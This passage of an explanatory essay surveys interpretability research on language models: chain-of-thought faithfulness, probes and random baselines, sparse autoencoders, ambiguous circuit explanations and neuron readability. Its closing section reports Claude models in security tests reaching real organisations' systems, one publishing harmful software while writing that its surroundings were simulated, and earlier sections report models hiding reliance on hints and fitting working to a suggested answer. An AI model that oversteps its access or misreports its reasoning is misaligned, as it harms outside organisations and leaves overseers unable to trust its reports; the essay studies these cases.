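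None of these experiments tests whether a model can report how it works something out, as the model was asked to do for 36 + 59. We could test this directly by training two copies of a model to add by different methods, checking the methods by intervention, and asking each copy how it adds. If both describe carrying the one, we should ignore their descriptions. If each describes its own method, and the extra training included no descriptions of that method, we would have good reason to take such reports about arithmetic seriously.

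### Reasoning written before the answer

Unlike an explanation given afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer with the written steps as part of its input. The steps don't always affect the answer in the way they appear to.

The Anthropic researchers who traced the sum also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and mentioned that somebody had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4, which looks like ordinary working, but the trace showed that it had obtained the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the problem instead needed a square root that the model could calculate, the trace showed that it did the calculation, and it reached the right answer regardless of the hint.

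*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' written reasoning acknowledges relying on a hint. Young gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor's opinion, and another claimed that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

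It did so in 69.7 per cent of cases overall, with rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. The rate rose from 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9 per cent for its successor, and from 56.3 to 68.3 per cent between two Qwen models.

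The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of judging the same texts, which began with a keyword search, gave 82.6 per cent overall, and 98.9 instead of 68.3 per cent for the newer Qwen model. An earlier study found rates of only 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference for DeepSeek-R1 partly to the more explicit hints in the new study. The models may also have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case it was correct to leave the hint out of the reasoning.

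People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases but never in its final answer.

A high acknowledgement rate also isn't enough to make the reasoning good evidence. We would need to know how often a model's reasoning includes a claim to have relied on a hint that made no difference, and Young judged only the cases in which the answer had switched. Suppose claims of reliance appear for 70 per cent of the hints that changed the answer and 50 per cent of those that didn't. Such a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, compared with 14 if the second figure were 5 per cent.

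This kind of test is becoming harder to run on some newer models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly ever, so there were few cases in which it had any influence to acknowledge.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests thinking of a chain of thought more as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's reasoning. On this view, the written steps should be most informative when a task is too long to do without them. One can test whether a model uses a step by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models this way, cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

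Suppose a model is asked which state lies 400 kilometres due east of Denver, and it writes that the Kansas border is about 250 kilometres away before answering "Kansas". We could change the 250 to 500 and let the model continue. If it then answers "Colorado", the written distance affects the answer. We would still have to look at the activations to find out whether the original 250 came from an internal map or a memorised sentence.

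## Structure found in random networks, and explanations that are not unique

Most of the evidence so far comes from training probes on a network's activations or editing those activations. These methods can give convincing results even when the network has learned nothing, and they can support conflicting explanations of the same network.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

A group of psychologists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Their software divided the scan into small cubes and tested whether the signal in each cube changed with the photographs. In some cubes it apparently did. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) explains that a typical scan has 130,000 cubes, so some are almost certain to pass the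 test by accident. If noise passes once in a thousand tries, about 130 cubes will pass.

*Go Figure* criticizes the common use of the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The psychologists made the narrower point that no active regions remained when they corrected for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, along with others that no such correction can fix. In one example, BERT, an older language model, had all its weights replaced by random numbers. A probe on its activations could still tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance. This is possible because each word still enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble these lists without erasing them. The probe can then learn from labelled reviews which scrambled lists tend to appear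 in favourable ones.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with different random weights. If k of B random copies score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do so well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them. A third test repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment with places worldwide on a small Pythia model with 160 million weights. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained list of numbers for each token. Those lists alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did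 slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. The small model therefore computes some geography, but much of what the probe detects is already in the lists for individual tokens.

The same paper acknowledges that outperforming random networks is an easy test to pass. In most of the earlier cases, the alternative to a world model is that the trained network uses rules of thumb, and such a network would pass many tests that a random one fails.

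### Meaningless labels

A probe is a small trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this by training the probe on a second task with meaningless labels.

Suppose the real task is to name the part of speech of each word in "the dog saw the cat". For the control task, software draws a random label for every word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever that word appears. "The" might become an adverb, "dog" a verb, "saw" a noun and "cat" an adverb. The right answers for the sentence are then adverb, verb, noun, adverb, adverb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated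 it for probes on ELMo, another older language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

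*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks assume the accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. That accuracy also depends on the network, because random labels are easier to learn when the network preserves the identity of each word very well. In the paper's experiments, selectivity ranked one kind of probe as the worst of those compared, while another test suggested the opposite.

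A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, errs in the other direction by saying that high selectivity shows that the network genuinely encodes the property. As a counterexample, Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes for Llama 2 on place names left out of the fit, and no probe could predict random coordinates for a new name. The control score would therefore be about zero and the selectivity high, even if the activations contained only each place's country.

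A better control preserves the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an edit would succeed if it used activations from a given step of a chain of thought. Edits using activations from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a step is. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in their main results beat this control. The equivalent for Llama 2 would be to shuffle coordinates only among places in the same country.

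### Readable features from random weights

Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, makes it hard to know which directions in a network's activations are worth examining. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It rewrites the activations x at one position in the text as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

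where b is a constant, each d is a direction (a "feature") and each f is the strength of that feature. The word "sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero at any one time. The hope is that each feature will then stand for one recognisable thing, such as French text. (Whether single neurons already do this was a matter of dispute in 2026, which the next section covers.)

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used 64 times as many features as the layer has numbers, with 32 active at a time. A layer with 4,000 numbers would get 256,000 features, far too many for people to label. Researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from the texts in which the feature is most active. They then give the model new texts with some tokens marked, and it uses the description to predict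 whether the marks show where the feature is active. If its predictions are accurate, the description counts as good and the feature as interpretable.

Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word entered the network as a new list of random numbers. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

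A little algebra shows how a random network can contain readable features. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of ingredients, such as particular words, of which only a few are present at a time. A random layer that multiplies its input by W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output contains the same few components in new directions, which a sparse autoencoder can find as easily as the old ones. Real layers also have a nonlinear step, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with such a step seemed to keep the sparse structure or even increase it.

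Features in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average interpretability score doesn't capture this difference, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also cite work on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

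### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Random baselines deal with structure that training didn't produce. They don't help when a trained network fits several explanations equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which steps the network takes.

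The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possibility. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute exclusive or (XOR) perfectly when everything else is switched off. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

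They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

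These numbers are less worrying than they sound. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has few cases to account for. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons they involve. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute up to four logic gates at once, they found fewer explanations per gate. A language model has to handle far more inputs and tasks, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts in which to find them. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

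Better interventions remove some of the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has a small example that can be pictured as a boiler with two thermostats, either of which can start it when the room gets cold. If we disconnect thermostat A, the heating still works, so B alone seems to explain it. If we disconnect B instead, A alone seems to explain it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if we hold an ice pack against A in a warm room, the boiler starts, which it wouldn't do if only B controlled it. Cooling B also starts the boiler, so the only explanation left is that both are connected. In a large network, the hard part is knowing where to intervene.

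### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour may not reveal how it works internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks that take a pixel's position as input and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces a picture that shows the network's entire behaviour.

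One of the networks Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, and software then randomly changed the networks that generated them. Over many generations, a visitor bred a picture of a skull. The researchers then used conventional training to make a network with the same layout, but random starting weights, copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

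We can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture, with one pixel for every input. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contains a patchwork of patterns that becomes symmetric only in the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a "fractured entangled representation" because it stores the two halves of the face separately and mixes them with other things.

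The patchwork might have been an artefact of looking at single neurons, since a network can store a feature across a combination of neurons. Kumar and colleagues therefore also looked at combinations, and changed the weights in random directions. The bred network still produced sensible variations on a skull, while the trained one still did not.

The result shows that identical behaviour doesn't imply similar internals, but it is much weaker evidence that language models are fractured. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from representing symmetry, whereas one that had to draw a million different skulls might. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, which could reflect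 either a unified method of counting or better coverage of separate cases. They also cite the 2024 study of taxi routes, but bad routes could result either from a faulty map or from losing track of the taxi's position on a good one.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions are supposed to distinguish between explanations that fit a network's behaviour equally well. The usual method is a more flexible form of the copying test from the exclusive-or study. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for a mapping that picks out this variable in the network's activations. The researcher then copies the variable's value from one run into another and counts how often the output matches what the algorithm would give. In most studies, the mapping is linear, which amounts to rotating the space of activations until the variable lines up with some of the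 axes.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative without a limit on the mapping, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under a few fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. Because the activations preserve all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can do all the reasoning itself by recovering the input, computing the algorithm's result, and choosing activations that make the network output that result.

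Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be found in practice. In their main language task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. An eight-layer nonlinear mapping matched this algorithm almost perfectly to a 410-million-weight Pythia model at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model started to get the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps.

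The linear mapping gave more plausible results, with a score that rose roughly in line with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument for linear mappings. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it too may have solved a small part of the task itself.

The simplest good reply to the theorem is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn from examples a mapping that works on new cases.

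Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored in a nonlinear form. This supports the restriction less than it seems to, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. Strict limits also lead to false negatives. For example, linear probes for black and white discs missed the board in Othello-GPT.

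Several explanations can clearly be true at once when they describe different levels. "The network tracks the board" and "the network applies many local rules such as the one for A4" can both be true of Othello-GPT, because the rules are how it tracks the board. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but they deliberately compared explanations at the same level. Two claims that assign different logic gates to the same neuron can't be reconciled by saying that one is more abstract. Either may be good enough for predicting or controlling the network, but finding out which steps it takes still requires an experiment that distinguishes between them.

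### Which earlier findings hold up

The board in Othello-GPT passes these checks well. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe did far worse on a random network than on the trained one, and Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding one fixed direction to the activations. A fixed direction can't work out which moves become legal elsewhere on the board, so the network must do that itself. This argument doesn't apply to Sutter and colleagues' mappings, which are elaborate enough to do such computation themselves.

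The intersection codes in the random-walk taxi network are similarly well supported. Beckmann and colleagues calculated them as simple averages, which leaves little room for a probe to learn the task. Inserting the code for a random intersection also worked far less often than inserting the right one.

These problems most weaken results that rest on probes alone. The small Pythia model shows that a probe can find a fair amount of geography in the tokens themselves, but we can't infer from it how much of Llama 2's much higher score would remain after the same comparison. The best remaining evidence is Barenholtz's finding that Llama 2 still has information about where places lie within their countries after what word vectors could predict is removed. Features from sparse autoencoders need similar caution. The one group of features that looked like a belief state in ordinary prose is interesting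 mainly because interventions on it had the expected effect, not because people could interpret it.

Modest claims about how a network computes something are safer. The edit to Claude 3.5 Haiku's table of one-digit sums is good evidence that the model uses the table, but it doesn't show that the two paths the researchers traced are the only correct account of how the model adds.

Negative results also need checking. In the bracket experiment, accuracy held up when Sharma and colleagues deleted the depth signal, but it would also have held up if a second mechanism in the network had taken over. A probe or sparse autoencoder that finds nothing may be unable to detect that kind of structure. One safeguard is to test it first on a case where the answer is known. Heap and colleagues did this with artificial data built from known features. Their sparse autoencoders recovered those features almost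 perfectly within a certain range of settings, but outside that range they would have missed features that were present.

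## What developers know about the models they build

The companies behind language models may not know what is in them, although many people assume that outsiders have to probe and guess only because the companies keep the answer secret. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues built the networks themselves and had the true street map, yet it took another team to find the map inside one of them.

### What a developer has

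A company that trains a model has the weights, the training data, versions saved during training and usually some unpublished research tools. Outsiders may see only the text the model produces. But none of the company's extra material describes what the network represents. The weights specify the network's arithmetic. The training data show what it could have learned but not what it retained, and the saved versions show when an ability appeared but not how it works. This is also true of Olmo 3, whose developers published all of this material.

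A developer can run some useful experiments that outsiders can't. For example, it can go back to a saved version of the model and repeat the rest of training with one thing changed. This can reveal what caused a behaviour even if nobody knows how the network produces it.

Developers admit that they can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not "why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted the same in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In October 2026 Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote of such systems that "we only understand that they work" in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional.

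Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how sparse autoencoders raised hopes in 2023 by finding features with clear meanings in a very small model. Confidence had fallen by 2025. Different teams had mapped the same model and reported different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to unrelated text.

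The trace of how Claude adds 36 and 59 came from a method built on such features. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model using sparse features that people can label. For a given input, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and keep the strongest links as a diagram. The imitation isn't exact, so the diagram misses some of the computation, and researchers check important links by intervening on the original model.

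### The words a model is ready to say

A newer method doesn't need a second network. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) drew on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly run without our awareness, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. The researchers looked for something in Claude that plays a similar role. They took no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

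They started with concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, relies on a table of numbers for each layer:

J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at that layer for one position in the text, and h′ is the list at the last layer, for the same position or a later one. The fraction is how much each number in h′ changes when each number in h changes slightly. The average covers many positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read h, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's final step, which turns last-layer activations into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

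The averaging separates a concept from the use a model is making of it at the moment. Suppose some pattern in the activations stands for France. Strengthening it raises the scores of different words depending on what the text asks about:

| The text asks for | France | Paris | euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| the capital | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| the currency | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| the country's name | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |

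In the first case alone, the pattern looks as if it meant "Paris". Only the average gives "France".

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. The J-lens also showed words such as "thoughts", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and switched to the next word of the output in the last few.

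A model's vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so mixtures of word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only mixtures of a few directions, and they call this set the J-space. They acknowledge that the exact limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary. Most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space. The model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it hadn't written down. In its public summary, Anthropic describes this more strongly, writing that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Anthropic also notes there that J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, which makes it less likely that the model struggled simply because the edit was large.

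Another experiment tested whether a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speech. If it does, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and removing words such as "honest" from its J-space largely undid the improvement.

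This is good evidence for readout and use. There is also some evidence for transfer, since the model can use the same representation of France to recall its capital, currency or continent. But the J-lens reveals much less about structure, because a list of active words doesn't show how the things they name are related. In its basic form, it also finds only concepts that a single token can name, so it would be a poor tool for finding something like the taxi network's intersection codes.

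Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, commented on the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the study changed during several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer has no clear counterpart to the brain's separate input processors, and that the workspace they describe operates within a single pass through the layers, whereas the brain's uses loops.

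### Were single neurons readable all along?

A neuron in a language model is a unit inside a layer. It computes one number from the layer's input, uses that number to scale a fixed list of numbers, and adds the result to the activations that later layers receive. For several years, most researchers thought it was hopeless to study a network by labelling its neurons one by one, even though this would be the obvious approach.

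The best-known example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things is one in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network stores unrelated things together because it has too few neurons to store them separately. In 2023 a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate the things that neurons mix together.

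In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence, much of which he had helped produce. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Another famous example was a circuit that seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata found that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

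He estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main job. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent is misleading because the two figures measure different things. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The network is the same, so the difference must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood.

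Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends a lot on the standard used. One neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which Cammarata regards as one function that has expanded to related text. Neel Nanda, who found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that explaining some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since it might do something else in combination with other neurons.

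*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of this dispute by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's computation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if we look only at its inputs, but in both cases it has the same effect of making the name "John" more likely.

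In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the outputs with the J-lens, so they could have missed a second concept if it had no one-token name. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a fact would still be spread over many of them, and they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

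The revision had started before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as learned features do. This let them trace computations directly through neurons, without training a second network to imitate the model.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues gave more detail in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. A judge given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is an easy test. In a harder test, simulating the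 neuron's activity from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

The 92.2 per cent came from one model. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token. The largest needed only 21.5 per cent, but it is so much bigger that this was about twenty times as many neurons. So as models grow, they need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but someone would have to read more neurons in total.

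The activations that pass between layers still have superposition. The taxi network's codes for intersections overlap, for example, even if its neurons are clear. In practice, neurons are useful but not always the best tool. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

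The old view rested partly on a low score from weak tools, which would have given that score whether or not the neurons were clean, so confidence in it should have been modest. The new view also calls for some caution, since Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and his survey of Qwen3-32B preliminary.

### What Claude took to be real

In 2026, four Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test required a model to retrieve a secret from a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

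Anthropic first described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it should not have made such strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

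To test this, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output the original had received, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original's written reasoning clearly described the evidence that way only about 1 per cent of the time. It described the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise did not address the question.

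The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original could raise the matter or not. The original had also been told that it had no internet access, and a reasonable reader would take that into account. Suppose that the instructions justify a credence of only 5 per cent that the surroundings are real, and that each realistic output is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One output should raise the credence to 17 per cent, two to 46 per cent and three to 77 per cent. The instructions can therefore excuse the first few misjudgements but not hundreds. (This assumes that the outputs are independent evidence. A sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all of them.)

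When the researchers paused the record and asked about real-world effects, Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible effects less often over time, even as evidence that the internet was real kept arriving. The share of answers that acknowledged them fell from about 88 per cent shortly after the model had committed to its plan to about 15 per cent by action 250, and later to nearly zero. It rose to about 40 per cent after software had replaced the long record with a summary. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note (27 per cent, against 13 per cent).

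The most informative experiments changed the record and let the model continue. Before the decisive step, adding signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. What it wrote about reality changed, and what it did hardly changed at all. The other models responded to different edits:

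| Model | What it wrote about its targets | Effect of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | simulated | Signs of a real system made no clear difference. An unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the original plan every time. |
| Internal research model | simulated, until it recognised a real company | It backed off in 5.5% of replays. This rose to 100% when its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. |
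| Claude Opus 4.7 | real, but part of the exercise | Evidence of a real business made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action from 69% to 23%. |

The internal research model's conclusions about reality seem to have guided its actions, while the important question for Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission.

Mythos 5 is harder to explain. It may have represented whether its surroundings were real but acted on that only when nearly certain, which would fit its response to the unambiguous statement. Alternatively, whether they were real may have had little influence on its actions. Anthropic found five places where the model wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but none came while it was considering a harmful action.

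Alternatively, the model may have just kept doing what it had been doing. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. That effect doesn't require the model to believe anything about the internet.

Mythos 5 may instead have represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were simulated, which would be more troubling. Anthropic looked for this with two tools. The first compares activations with those that typically come before a given word. In sentences that called the surroundings simulated, it detected signs of words like "perhaps" slightly more often than in similar text (11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent).

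The second tool uses a language model to describe activations in prose, and its descriptions are sometimes made up. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 had referred to a simulation, 44 came with a description of something as real. The model may have known that it was real, or its activations may only have reflected that a web page looked genuine, which should leave some trace in any competent reader, even one that has concluded the page is a very good fake. To tell these cases apart, researchers could first apply the tool to models working in equally convincing simulations, then edit the signal and see whether the model's actions change.

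Anthropic called the evidence from these tools inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and reported that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. There is good evidence that the model's statements about the simulation were a poor summary of what it had seen, but much weaker evidence that the model knew this.

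The training records didn't settle the matter either. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may incline models to assume that they are in one. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes in one stage of training, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings weren't real, which was true. But these excuses became rarer as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

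In an experiment that only the developer could run, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it further with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as impossible tasks where only giving up earns a reward. The average severity of biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the released model. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such tasks out of the released model's training.

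### Who can check

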